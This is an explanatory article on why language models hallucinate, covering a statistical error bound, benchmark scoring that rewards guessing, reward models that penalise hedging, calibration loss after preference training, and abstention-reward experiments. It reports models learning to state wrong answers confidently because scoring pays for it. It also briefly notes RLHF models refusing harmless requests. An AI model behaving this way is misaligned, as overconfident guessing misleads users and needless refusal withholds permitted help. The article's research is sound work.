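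The arithmetic explains both results. A random guess among four letters earns −1.75 on average, which is better than abstaining when abstaining scores −3 but worse when it scores 0. When abstaining scores 0, answering has the higher expected score only if the model is more than 60% likely to be right. So Goldberg's argument that invented answers score badly "in the long run" works only if abstaining scores better.

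That may be partly why the evidence on human feedback is mixed. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes the effect of human feedback on hallucination as still debated, but notes earlier evidence that it improved truthfulness on several tests.

### Why pretrained models make errors

Pretrained models already invent facts, so bad fine-tuning examples can't be the whole explanation. Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang give a statistical reason for this in a September 2025 OpenAI preprint. They compare writing a valid statement with the apparently easier task of recognising one.

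Suppose every plausible output is either valid or an error, and the training text contains only valid ones. Now set a yes-or-no test, "is this output valid?", in which half the items come from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can take this test. It says yes if it gives an output a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and no otherwise. If |V| is the number of valid outputs, then

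error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is how often the model generates an error, and the misclassification rate is how often it fails the yes-or-no test. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those of the training text. It is the difference between the model's total probability for the outputs it accepts as valid and the training text's total probability for those same outputs.

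In the proof, twice the misclassification rate equals the share of all errors that the model accepts plus the share of training text that it rejects. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model's probability of generating an accepted error is at least the share of all errors that it accepts. The share of training text it rejects is within δ of the probability that the model itself gives to rejected outputs. Some of that probability belongs to errors. The rest belongs to valid outputs, which have a probability of at most 1/|E| each and therefore at most |V|/|E| in total. Adding these up gives the bound.

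For example, suppose the training text never gives a person's birthday. No model can then do better than chance at recognising the right date, so the misclassification rate is one half. With 364 wrong dates and one right one, a model that must always name a date has an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364 − δ. When δ is small, this is about 99.7%, the same as for a random guess.

Kalai and Vempala showed in 2024 how to estimate the share of such facts from the training text. The method goes back to Alan Turing, who used the number of things seen exactly once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The 2025 version extends the result to questions and to training text that includes "I don't know".

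The full theorem subtracts several corrections, including (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. This correction alone is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and 1.5 points for 100 million. With a million examples, if 20% of facts appear only once, the theorem's lower bound on the error rate is therefore at most about 8%. The bound is informative only for very large training sets, such as those used in pretraining.

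The preprint constructs a model to show that the bound is nearly tight, and this model also helps explain why imitation fails. It memorises every fact it has seen. For the rest, it says "I don't know" exactly as often as the training text does and otherwise picks an answer at random. It imitates the text in this respect, but how often other people wrote "I don't know" has nothing to do with what the model knows. Kang and colleagues' third model had the same fault.

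In this theory, errors can come from a model being badly suited to a task, as well as from missing facts. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 gave the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as 2 or 3, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled the word out and counted correctly. False claims in the training text also cause errors, but the theorem excludes them by assuming the text has none.

### What the bound doesn't prove

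The theorem does not show that language models will always hallucinate, and the preprint rejects that reading. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and outputs "I don't know" for everything else makes no errors, and the theorem does not rule it out. Some readers have still taken the theorem to mean that hallucinations are unavoidable. Illinois Tech's *Hallucinations are inherent to AI*, a library guide for students, cites the preprint in support of the statement that they are "inevitable".

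The bound does not force such a program to make errors, because its δ is large. It says "I don't know" far more often than ordinary text does. Pretraining keeps δ small by rewarding a model for matching the probabilities of its training text, but later training does not aim for this match. The preprint reproduces calibration plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that confidence matched accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. A developer can then train the model to abstain more often, and the bound does not imply that this must fail.

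The theorem's kind of calibration is different from the kind that matters for choosing a threshold, though the two are easily confused. A model that abstained whenever it was unsure and stated its confidence accurately whenever it answered would still have a large δ. A model can therefore have a well-placed threshold and reliable confidence despite a large δ.

The papers also differ on what counts as an error. *Innovation* (2026) points out that Kalai and Vempala's original framework has no notion of truth apart from the source documents. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain, even a true one. The 2025 preprint avoids this by letting the valid outputs be any set, so they can include true statements missing from the training text. It still treats a long biography with one false date and one that is wrong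 throughout as equally erroneous, and acknowledges that degrees of error would be more natural there.

### How right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Even if later training could remove these errors, many remain, which the preprint attributes to the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or an abstention. This is the case of λ = 0, where the threshold for answering is zero.

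Under accuracy scoring, an abstention always scores 0. At least one possible answer has some chance of being right, so its expected score is above 0, and abstaining is never the best choice. This holds whatever the model believes about the answer. It also holds for models that can search the web, since they still have to decide whether to answer when the search finds nothing.

Kalai and his co-authors examined ten influential benchmarks to see how common such scoring is. Eight came from two public leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The others were SWE-bench, which tests programming, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Nine of the ten gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 points for a reply that doesn't help with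 the problem and 5 or 6 for a fair one with factual errors, so a model may still score higher by inventing an answer than by abstaining.

They argue that adding a few hallucination tests won't change this. One test can fix a habit like opening too many replies with "Certainly", because dropping the word doesn't lower a model's scores on other tests, but abstaining more often lowers its scores on nearly all of them. They would therefore change the scoring of the main benchmarks and state the penalty for errors in the question.

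The survey shows what these ten benchmarks reward, but the sample is small and not ideal for this purpose. Several of the benchmarks test mathematics, programming or following instructions. Marking a faulty software patch as a failure probably has little effect on whether a model invents a birthday, unless the habit of always attempting an answer spreads from one kind of task to the other, which the preprint doesn't test. HELM's wider collection also includes questions where "I don't know" is the correct answer, and Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error alongside accuracy.

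The argument has a larger gap in how benchmarks affect models. OpenAI concedes on its web page about the preprint that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Scores affect models only if developers train on them or use them to choose between candidate models. Kang and colleagues' experiment shows that a model does learn to guess when its training reward treats abstentions as errors. But the preprint doesn't measure how much leaderboard scores affect the rewards that developers use, or how many fewer errors a model would make if the leaderboards changed.

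Developers can evidently resist the incentive, since OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it scored slightly lower on SimpleQA accuracy than the older, guess-prone o4-mini. They can penalise errors in training without waiting for the leaderboards to change, though their models may rank slightly lower on accuracy.

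## What human preferences and reward models pay for

A reward model scores correct answers, wrong answers and "I don't know". These scores imply a penalty for errors and a threshold for answering.

### The threshold that a reward model implies

Suppose a reward model gives correct answers an average score of Rc, wrong answers Rw and abstentions Ra, and that Rc is higher than Rw. If a model's answer has a probability q of being correct, its expected score for answering is

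q × Rc + (1 − q) × Rw

Abstaining earns Ra, so answering pays when

q > (Ra − Rw) / (Rc − Rw)

With scores of 1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, this threshold becomes the familiar λ/(1 + λ). Adding the same amount to all three scores, or doubling them, doesn't change the threshold, because it depends only on where the score for abstaining falls relative to the other two.

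If correct answers score 2 on average, wrong ones −1 and abstentions 0.5, the score for abstaining is halfway between the other two, so the threshold is 0.5. If the averages are 2, 1 and 0, the formula gives a threshold of −1. Every probability is above that, so the model should always answer, even when it is almost certainly wrong. In this case λ is −0.5, which means that a wrong answer scores half as much as a correct one instead of being penalized.

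Raters can produce scores like these without liking errors if they often fail to spot them. In a made-up example, a wrong answer scores −1 when raters recognise the error and 2, the same as a correct answer, when they don't. An abstention scores 0.5.

| Share of errors that raters spot | Average score of a wrong answer | Implied threshold |
|---|---|---|
| All | −1 | 0.5 |
| Three quarters | −0.25 | 0.33 |
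| Half | 0.5 | 0 |
| One third | 1 | −0.5 |

Once raters miss half the errors, the model gains nothing by abstaining. This account also suggests that the threshold varies between subjects according to how easily raters can check an answer, not how much an error matters. An obscure medical question could easily end up with a lower threshold than a question about a famous film.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) hypothesizes that people are more likely to believe a statement if it is phrased confidently. If so, when a model learns to sound sure, raters catch a smaller share of its errors, which further lowers the threshold for answering.

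### What a choice between two replies records

Raters usually pick the better of two replies instead of scoring each one. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, give the standard loss for fitting a reward model to these choices:

loss = −log σ(R_chosen − R_rejected)

Here σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns a difference between scores into a probability. If a reward model fits the data well, the difference between its scores for two replies equals the natural logarithm of the odds that raters choose one over the other. If raters choose one reply nine times out of ten, the difference is ln 9, or about 2.2, and if they choose it 99 times out of 100, it is about 4.6.

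So the difference in reward measures how consistently raters prefer one reply to another, not how much the worse reply would harm someone who believed it. If raters reject a wrong release date 90% of the time and a wrong drug dose 90% of the time, both errors score 2.2 points below the correct answer. This fits Schulman's complaint that OpenAI's reward model gave no useful signal of how much better one reply was than another.

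Such choices often produce low thresholds. Suppose raters prefer a correct answer to an abstention nine times out of ten, and an abstention to a wrong answer three times out of four. The differences in reward are 2.2 and 1.1, so the threshold is 1.1/3.3, or one third. To reach the 0.9 threshold that suited drug dosing in the earlier example, the difference between abstaining and being wrong would have to be nine times the difference between being correct and abstaining. If raters still preferred a correct answer to an abstention nine times out of ten, they would have to favour abstention over a wrong answer by odds of about 387 million to one.

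The threshold can reach 0.9 more easily if raters only slightly prefer a correct answer to "I don't know". If they choose the correct answer only 60% of the time, a threshold of 0.9 requires them to choose "I don't know" over a wrong answer about 97.5% of the time. But raters who can tell that an answer is correct will probably choose it over "I don't know" much more than 60% of the time.

### The penalty for drifting from the starting model

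When developers train a model to maximise reward, they usually also penalise it for moving away from the model it started as, which keeps training from exploiting quirks in the reward model. If β is the strength of this penalty, the best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies each reply's starting probability by e^(reward/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Leng and colleagues give a version of this relation for DPO, which treats a reply's reward as β times the logarithm of the ratio of its trained probability to its starting probability.

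This makes the threshold more gradual. Take the scores of 2, −1 and 0.5 again, and a type of question the model has a one in three chance of getting right. Answering scores 0 on average and abstaining scores 0.5, so under the strict rule the model should always abstain. Suppose it starts out abstaining on 1% of these questions, and treat all its possible answers as one option. Training with a weak penalty (β = 0.1) raises abstention to about 60%, while training with a stronger one (β = 0.5) raises it only to 2.7%.

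The starting model therefore matters a lot, because a model that never abstains before this stage will not abstain afterwards either. Goldberg raised this problem about reinforcement learning in general. A strong drift penalty can also preserve some of the abstentions that the model learned in supervised fine-tuning, even if the reward model always scores answers above abstentions.

### How raters and reward models score doubt

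Most experiments on reward models have tested hedges. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) reports the scores that an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project gave to replies to questions such as "What is the capital of X?" Each reply contained only an opening phrase. Plain openings averaged 4.03, emphatic ones (along the lines of "I'm certain it's") averaged 0.82, and hedged ones averaged −1.86. None of the replies named a city, so wording alone produced these differences.

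Zhou and colleagues then looked at four preference datasets used to train that reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. Raters showed a small bias against hedging but no preference for emphasis, choosing plain texts slightly more often than emphatic ones.

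Some of the raters' apparent bias against hedging may be a preference for correct answers. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine chat models multiple-choice questions, the models' hedged answers were right 32% of the time and their emphatic ones 53%. If hedged texts in the preference data were also less accurate, raters may have rejected some of them for being wrong.

The reward model favored plain openings over hedged ones much more strongly than the raters did. Under the standard loss, a score difference of 5.89 means that raters would choose the plain opening more than 99% of the time. If "9% less often" means roughly 45% against 55%, the raters' choices imply a difference of only about 0.2. Perhaps the reward model exaggerated a slight preference, or unfinished sentences produce strange scores.

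The models' own wording shifted as these scores would suggest. In the GPT-3 family, the base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning hedged more often than they were emphatic, while the version trained with RLHF was emphatic more often than it hedged. Llama 2's base and chat models differed in the same way, although the chat models had been through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. Plain wording isn't neutral either, since people in Zhou and colleagues' user trial relied on plain answers about as much as on emphatic ones.

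Leng and colleagues tested numerical confidence instead of phrases. They took pairs of replies from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and added a line to each reply giving a confidence from 0 to 10. When two copies of a reply differed only in this number, the reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, whether the reply was good or bad. When the better reply in a pair had a low number and the worse one had a high number, the reward models chose the worse reply much more often than they did without the numbers.

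Leng and colleagues also asked language models to state their confidence in answers to common-sense questions. The models gave a broad range of numbers before preference training and mostly high ones afterward. To correct this, the researchers retrained the reward model to favour high confidence in replies that raters had chosen and low confidence in those they had rejected. They also tried a simpler method that leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts its scores during training.

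On the common-sense questions, the simpler method cut Llama 3 8B's calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.17 to 0.05. It did not improve discrimination, the chance that the model gave a right answer a higher confidence than a wrong one, which stayed at 0.58.

### When a hedge costs more than an error

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough study of these penalties. The researchers tested five open reward models, including OpenAssistant's and the model that then led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. The questions came from four collections covering mathematics, academic knowledge, general knowledge and reasoning. Each answer appeared in a plain form, "The answer is...", and a hedged one, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...".

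They argue that a good reward model should rank the replies in this order:

1. a plain correct answer
2. a hedged correct answer
3. a hedged wrong answer
4. a plain wrong answer

With this ranking, hedging lowers the model's reward when its answer is right and raises it when its answer is wrong, so hedging increases the expected reward only when the model is unsure enough. If a reward model instead scores unhedged answers higher whether or not they are right, hedging lowers the expected reward at every level of confidence.

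Fein and colleagues found that the plain wrong answer usually outscored the hedged wrong one in 19 of the 20 combinations of reward model and question set. The exception was the Allen Institute for AI's reward model on PlausibleQA, a general-knowledge set, where the hedged wrong answer scored higher 63% of the time. The leaderboard's top model, Skywork-Llama-8B, scored the hedged wrong answer higher in only 0.7% of cases on the mathematics questions.

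Adding a hedge to the correct answer also made reward models less accurate at choosing it over a wrong one, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On the mathematics questions, all five models scored an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged correct one more than half the time. A language model trained on such scores could get a higher reward for stating a wrong answer without doubt than for giving the right one with some doubt.

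The penalty hardly depended on whether the reward model ranked the answers correctly. On MMLU, a large set of academic questions, the three Skywork models preferred the plain form of the correct answer in more than 99% of cases where their ranking was correct and more than 95% where it was incorrect.

Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the bias without retraining. They compared a reward model's internal activations for hedged replies with those for the same answers stated plainly, and found a single direction for hedging, much as Itai and colleagues did for abstention. They removed the part of each activation along this direction before the reward model computed its score.

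| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong answer on MMLU, before | After | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged, all sets, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 37.6% | 48.9% | 9.4 points | −3.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 2.9% | 82.9% | 30.6 points | −1.5 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 6.1% | 69.7% | 23.1 points | 1.8 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 28.3% | 80.4% | 22.6 points | 0.5 points |
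| Skywork-Llama-8B | 2.4% | 47.1% | 27.1 points | 0.8 points |

The loss of accuracy almost disappeared, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. The reward models also treated hedges more sensibly. On MMLU, the Skywork models now preferred the plain correct answer in 63% to 70% of cases where they ranked the answers correctly, and in 34% to 50% of cases where they didn't.

This is an impressive result for a change that takes so little effort, but the change mostly removes a penalty and doesn't produce the ideal ranking. Skywork-Llama-8B went from nearly always favouring the plain wrong answer to choosing at close to random. The change was less reliable for stated confidence. It roughly doubled the correlation between the confidence that Skywork-Qwen-8B favoured and its accuracy, from 0.18 to 0.39, but cut Skywork-Llama-8B's from 0.35 to 0.13. A weaker version avoided that loss,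 so the direction probably contains both the bias and some useful information about confidence.

Fein and colleagues did not train language models with either the original or the changed reward models, so how much of the bias a language model would pick up remains an open question. They say it could depend on the starting model and the training algorithm.

### Evidence on abstention itself

None of these experiments included "I don't know" among the replies. They show how reward models score answers that express doubt, but the threshold formula also requires the score for giving no answer, measured on the same questions as the scores for correct and wrong answers. A reward model could give "I'm not sure, but I think it's Weghorst" a low score and still give a polite abstention a high one. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) states that raters penalise "I don't know", but offers no data of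 its own.

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that answer from supplied documents, where abstaining is right if the documents don't contain the answer. Fourteen open language models used as reward models, along with some specialist reward models, scored only slightly above chance on a general test that included justified abstentions. Most of them favoured shorter replies. Further training on preference pairs made for this purpose improved the results, most of all for abstention when the evidence was missing.

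For their legal test, Franzone and colleagues took questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria and removed the relevant passage from half of the document sets. An abstention always beat an attempted answer when the passage was missing, but any attempted answer, even a wrong one, beat an abstention when the passage was present. In the formula, Rw is therefore higher than Ra for every question that the documents can answer, so the threshold for those questions is negative. A model trained on these data learns to notice missing documents, which is useful, but also to guess when it has the right document and can't understand it.

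These studies all use open reward models, many of them small, so they do not establish how the leading laboratories train their models. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) notes that developers have not documented the reward functions for frontier reasoning models. Those developers may have corrected the bias against expressing doubt years ago. They also use verifiable rewards, which can penalise errors that a human rater would miss.

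Some evidence suggests that human feedback can also make models more cautious. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that a model can become too cautious after RLHF, refusing harmless requests or "excessively hedging", and suggests that poorly specified instructions to raters can cause unwanted behaviour. RLHF also greatly improved GPT-4's accuracy on TruthfulQA. Whether raters reward guessing probably depends on what developers tell them to look for.

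### Calibration before and after preference training

More is known about calibration, since anyone with access to a model's probabilities can measure it before and after training. The GPT-4 calibration plots that Kalai and his co-authors reproduced come from OpenAI's report on the model and cover a subset of MMLU. OpenAI describes the damage to calibration from post-training as significant. The pretrained and post-trained versions did about equally well on average on OpenAI's multiple-choice exams, so a general loss of ability is unlikely to explain the worse calibration.

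*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. Pretraining should calibrate a model's answers as long as the model can predict, from the question alone, how likely it is to give each answer. The theory doesn't rule out calibration after RLHF, DPO or training with verifiable rewards, but it gives no reason to expect it.

RLHF's damage to calibration may be easy to repair. Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that models trained with RLHF looked very badly calibrated, but that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. A temperature of 2.5 means dividing the model's raw scores for the options by 2.5 before converting them into probabilities. With two options, a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.71. A threshold of 0.9 on the uncorrected confidence would therefore let through answers with only about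 a 71% chance of being right.

Adjusting the temperature doesn't change the model's most probable answer, so it helps only a system that reads the probabilities and decides whether to release an answer. It doesn't by itself make the model say "I don't know". The Anthropic paper called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

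*The Alignment Tax* (2026) concludes that RLHF compresses a model's uncertainty into a narrow range, which makes its probabilities inaccurate but preserves their order. A simple recalibration cut the calibration error from 0.182 to 0.021 on 790 questions. But the order was not very informative to begin with, since the chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one was only 0.6. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that a separate temperature for each token worked better than earlier corrections, because RLHF doesn't shift calibration by the same amount everywhere.

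*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison, reports more worrying results. It tested the base and assistant-trained versions of five open models on 22,267 factual questions. From the base to the assistant versions, calibration error rose by as much as 15.5 times, and the number of wrong answers given with a confidence of at least 0.95 rose by 10 to 35 times. The paper's counts give the following operating points for a system that releases only answers at or above that confidence.

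| Model | Coverage, base | Coverage, assistant | Selective accuracy, base | Selective accuracy, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 11% | 25% | 96% | 75% |
| Qwen3 8B | 9% | 31% | 97% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 25% | 97% | 89% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 8% | 24% | 97% | 89% |
| Qwen3 14B | 13% | 40% | 96% | 77% |

The 35-fold rise was in Qwen3 8B, whose confident errors went from 50 to 1,768. Its confident correct answers also rose, from 1,885 to 5,140, because the same threshold of 0.95 had become much looser and let through more answers of both kinds. A user who didn't know this would expect at most one error in 20 answers and get about five.

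Raising the threshold could undo this if the assistant versions still gave their right answers more confidence than their wrong ones, but a result from Huang and colleagues suggests that this ability can weaken too. They asked models the same question several times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning, which is a common way to detect guessing. This measure ranked a right answer above a wrong one 78% of the time in base models, but only 51% of the time in the assistant versions, barely better than chance. Many of the confident errors were the same on every attempt, so repeated sampling would not expose them. This result conflicts with the view that post-training only rescales confidence, though the measure differs from the token probabilities used in the other studies.

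Chat formatting explains part of the rise in confident errors. Huang and colleagues also gave the assistant models the same prompts as the base models, without chat markers. Confident errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the base models, so training had changed the models themselves. Removing the chat format eliminated about half of the increase for Mistral 7B, two thirds for Qwen3 8B and 85% for Llama 3 8B. These counts don't support Huang and colleagues' claim that most of the increase comes from the change in the models themselves. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a related effect, in which assistant models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

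Supervised fine-tuning is also partly responsible. Huang and colleagues tracked successive versions in the Llama 3.1 8B family and found that supervised fine-tuning had already narrowed the range of answers the model considered. Preference training then widened the gap between its first choice and the alternatives. They limited how far DPO could widen this gap, with a tighter limit when the model was uncertain, and this cut confident errors in Mistral 7B by up to 35% compared with ordinary DPO.

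Calibration error can also fall simply because a model that states high confidence in nearly everything gets more questions right. Leng and colleagues conclude that ordinary preference training made calibration worse, but when Llama 3 8B answered directly, its calibration error fell on four of their six tests. On the common-sense questions, it fell from 0.21 to 0.17 while accuracy rose from 72% to 76%. For Mistral 7B, where accuracy changed less, the error rose on five of the six tests.

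*Know When You're Wrong* (2026), which compares three ways of training Qwen3-4B on the same data, makes the same point about reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy only by raising accuracy. Supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning lowered the average calibration error to 0.034. For tasks that required written answers, the training examples were the model's own correct answers, so they probably contained few of the unfamiliar facts that make imitation risky.

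Developers may be able to make an assistant both helpful and well calibrated. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) averaged a model's weights from before and after alignment, which takes almost no computing. Some of the mixtures were more accurate than either version and recovered much of the calibration lost in alignment.

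## Training experiments with a fixed penalty for wrong answers

A developer who trains with verifiable rewards can set the error penalty directly instead of leaving it to raters. Decision theory then gives the threshold for answering that the model should learn. Some models trained this way learn to abstain mainly on questions they would get wrong, but others learn to answer every question or none.

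### How GRPO compares replies

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model replies to the same question several times, and a program or another language model gives each reply a reward. A reply's advantage is the difference between its reward and the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and replies with a negative advantage less likely. If every reply earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

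Suppose a model replies eight times to the question about the Dutch goalscorer. Two replies are correct, four are wrong and two are abstentions. The table gives the advantages under a right-or-wrong reward and under a ternary reward, which has a separate value for abstaining.

| Reply | Right-or-wrong reward | Advantage | Ternary reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1.73 | 1 | 1.51 |
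| Abstention | −1 | −0.58 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Wrong | −1 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |

Under the right-or-wrong reward, an abstention has the same negative advantage as an error, so training makes both rarer. Under the ternary reward, the abstention has a positive advantage because most of the attempted answers were wrong. If six replies had been correct, one wrong and one an abstention, the abstention would have scored below average, and the model would have learned to answer.

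This works for any penalty λ. If a group of n replies has c correct answers and w wrong ones, its average reward is (c − λw)/n. An abstention earns 0, which is above average when c is less than λw, that is, when less than λ/(1 + λ) of the attempts are correct. GRPO therefore applies Chow's threshold to each question separately, using the success rate of the model's own attempts to estimate q.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) credit Godin and colleagues with proposing the ternary reward for question answering in 2019, and report that it improved precision.

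### What right-or-wrong rewards do to abstention

*AbstentionBench*, from 2025, is a collection of 20 datasets that test whether models abstain when they should. Pan and colleagues, who tested their own method on it, list six kinds of question it includes, among them questions with false premises, out-of-date information or missing context. They also say its results showed no direct relationship between a model's accuracy and how well it abstains. *Honesty over Accuracy* cites *AbstentionBench* among several studies in which models became worse at abstaining after training with verifiable rewards.

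*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, by Song, Shi and Zhao, examined unanswerable mathematics problems. Such a problem might define x and then ask for x² + y without defining y. According to *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026), the paper found that reinforcement learning made models less likely to decline these problems. Adding unanswerable problems to the training data, with a reward for declining them, restored the models' tendency to decline.

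*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of the reward by training two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with two versions of it. Both versions gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, but an abstention earned −1 in the first and 0 in the second. The second version has an error penalty of 1, so its threshold for answering is 0.5.

All the training questions came from CRAG, a set of factual questions. Wei and colleagues tested the models on CRAG and on three other sets, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, with and without retrieved documents in the prompt. The coverage and selective accuracy in this table are calculated from their averages over the four sets.

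| Model | Coverage: untrained | Right-or-wrong | Ternary | Selective accuracy: untrained | Right-or-wrong | Ternary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, with documents | 92% | 100% | 63% | 41% | 52% | 70% |
| Qwen, with documents | 85% | 98% | 52% | 45% | 49% | 72% |
| Llama, without | 85% | 100% | 52% | 38% | 37% | 60% |
| Qwen, without | 84% | 99% | 32% | 27% | 29% | 59% |

The right-or-wrong reward almost eliminated abstention. For Llama with documents, switching to the ternary reward reduced wrong answers from 47.7% of all questions to 18.8%. Correct answers also fell, from 52.2% to 44.4%, so the model avoided nearly four errors for each correct answer it lost. Truthfulness, which Wei and colleagues define as the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, rose from 4.5 to 25.6. The model still gave more correct answers than before any training, when it got 37.7% right.

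The ternary models abstained selectively. On a subset of CRAG questions that almost no version of Llama could answer, the ternary model abstained 84.5% of the time, while the right-or-wrong model gave a wrong answer nearly every time. Training on examples labelled "I don't know" generalized much less well. A Llama model fine-tuned this way abstained on 91.3% of the grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K, most of which it could solve before training. The ternary model abstained on 2.7% and got 84.6% right.

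The threshold transferred less well to MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. A threshold of 0.5 should keep the truthfulness score at zero or above, since the model can always abstain, but every ternary model scored below zero on MuSiQue. Llama without documents answered 8.2% of the questions correctly and 16.0% incorrectly, so only about a third of its answers were correct.

Wei and colleagues also tried abstention rewards of −0.5 and 0.5, which imply answering thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75. As the reward rose from −0.5 to 0 to 0.5, wrong answers on CRAG fell from 26.9% to 19.4% to 15.8%, and abstentions rose from 15.4% to 24.0% to 33.7%. They recommend a reward of 0 because it gave the highest truthfulness, a score that adds one point for a correct answer and subtracts one for an error. If an error subtracted three points instead, the model trained with a reward of 0.5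 would have scored best.

### One model for each penalty

*Honesty over Accuracy* reports experiments with a wider range of penalties, with a separate model trained for each. The main task is a logic puzzle in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is who. With no penalty, Qwen3-1.7B almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of λ = 1, it abstained on about 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% of the hard ones, and errors fell below 2%.

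By step 80, the model trained with λ = 10 was abstaining on 97% of the easy puzzles. By step 300 this had fallen back to 10%, but the model still abstained on more than 95% of the hard ones. The model trained with λ = 20 ended up abstaining on every puzzle.

That collapse was a failure of training, because a better policy existed. Always abstaining scores zero, whereas the model trained with λ = 10 would have averaged 0.559 per puzzle even with a penalty of 20 for each wrong answer.

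The results were less tidy for Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics. With no penalty, the model got 88.6% of problems right and 11.4% wrong. With a penalty of λ = 1, it got 87.6% right and 6.25% wrong, so it avoided about five errors for each correct answer it lost. With λ = 10, errors fell to 2.75%, but correct answers fell to about 63%. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 therefore lost about seven correct answers for each error avoided, which is worthwhile only if an error is at least seven times as bad as a correct answer is good. These results are good because the threshold moved in the right direction and by a reasonable amount.

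### Rewards that depend on the question

Another approach is to reward abstention only where appropriate. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable problems. On an answerable problem, a correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer earned 0, and "I don't know" earned −1. On an unanswerable problem, abstaining earned 0.3, or 1 if the model also correctly explained what was missing.

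This reward teaches a model to spot missing information, which is different from recognising that it can't solve a problem. Suppose the model has no idea how to solve a problem, so any answer would be wrong and earn 0. If u is the probability that the problem is unanswerable, abstaining and correctly explaining what is missing earns u − (1 − u) on average, which is positive only when u is above 0.5. If the model can't explain what is missing, u has to be above 0.77. Below these thresholds, a wrong answer earns more on average than abstaining.

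Liang and colleagues varied the penalty for abstaining on answerable problems and also trained a version without unanswerable problems.

| Version | Correct, answerable problems | Abstained, answerable problems | Abstained, unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| No penalty | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% |
| Penalty of 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |
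| No unanswerable problems | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% |

Without the penalty, the model abstained far too often, because a doubtful abstention could never score worse than an error. The penalty largely corrected this. The model trained without unanswerable problems solved more of the answerable ones than any other model, but it hardly ever abstained. The larger penalty gave slightly better results than the smaller one on both kinds of problem, though the difference may be chance variation between runs.

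Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, used a similar reward, but with no penalty for errors, on questions about when things happened. They also found a trade-off between accuracy and abstention, and say the right reward and mix of training questions are still hard to find.

When Pan and colleagues put TIAR's moving reward for abstaining directly into GRPO, the higher reward for abstaining on hard questions raised the group's average and shrank the advantage of the rare correct answers. They therefore compute the advantages with the ordinary ternary reward and then add 1 − 2p to the advantage of each abstention, where p is the share of attempts that were correct. In the goalscorer example, p is one third, so the advantage of abstaining rises from 0.30 to 0.63.

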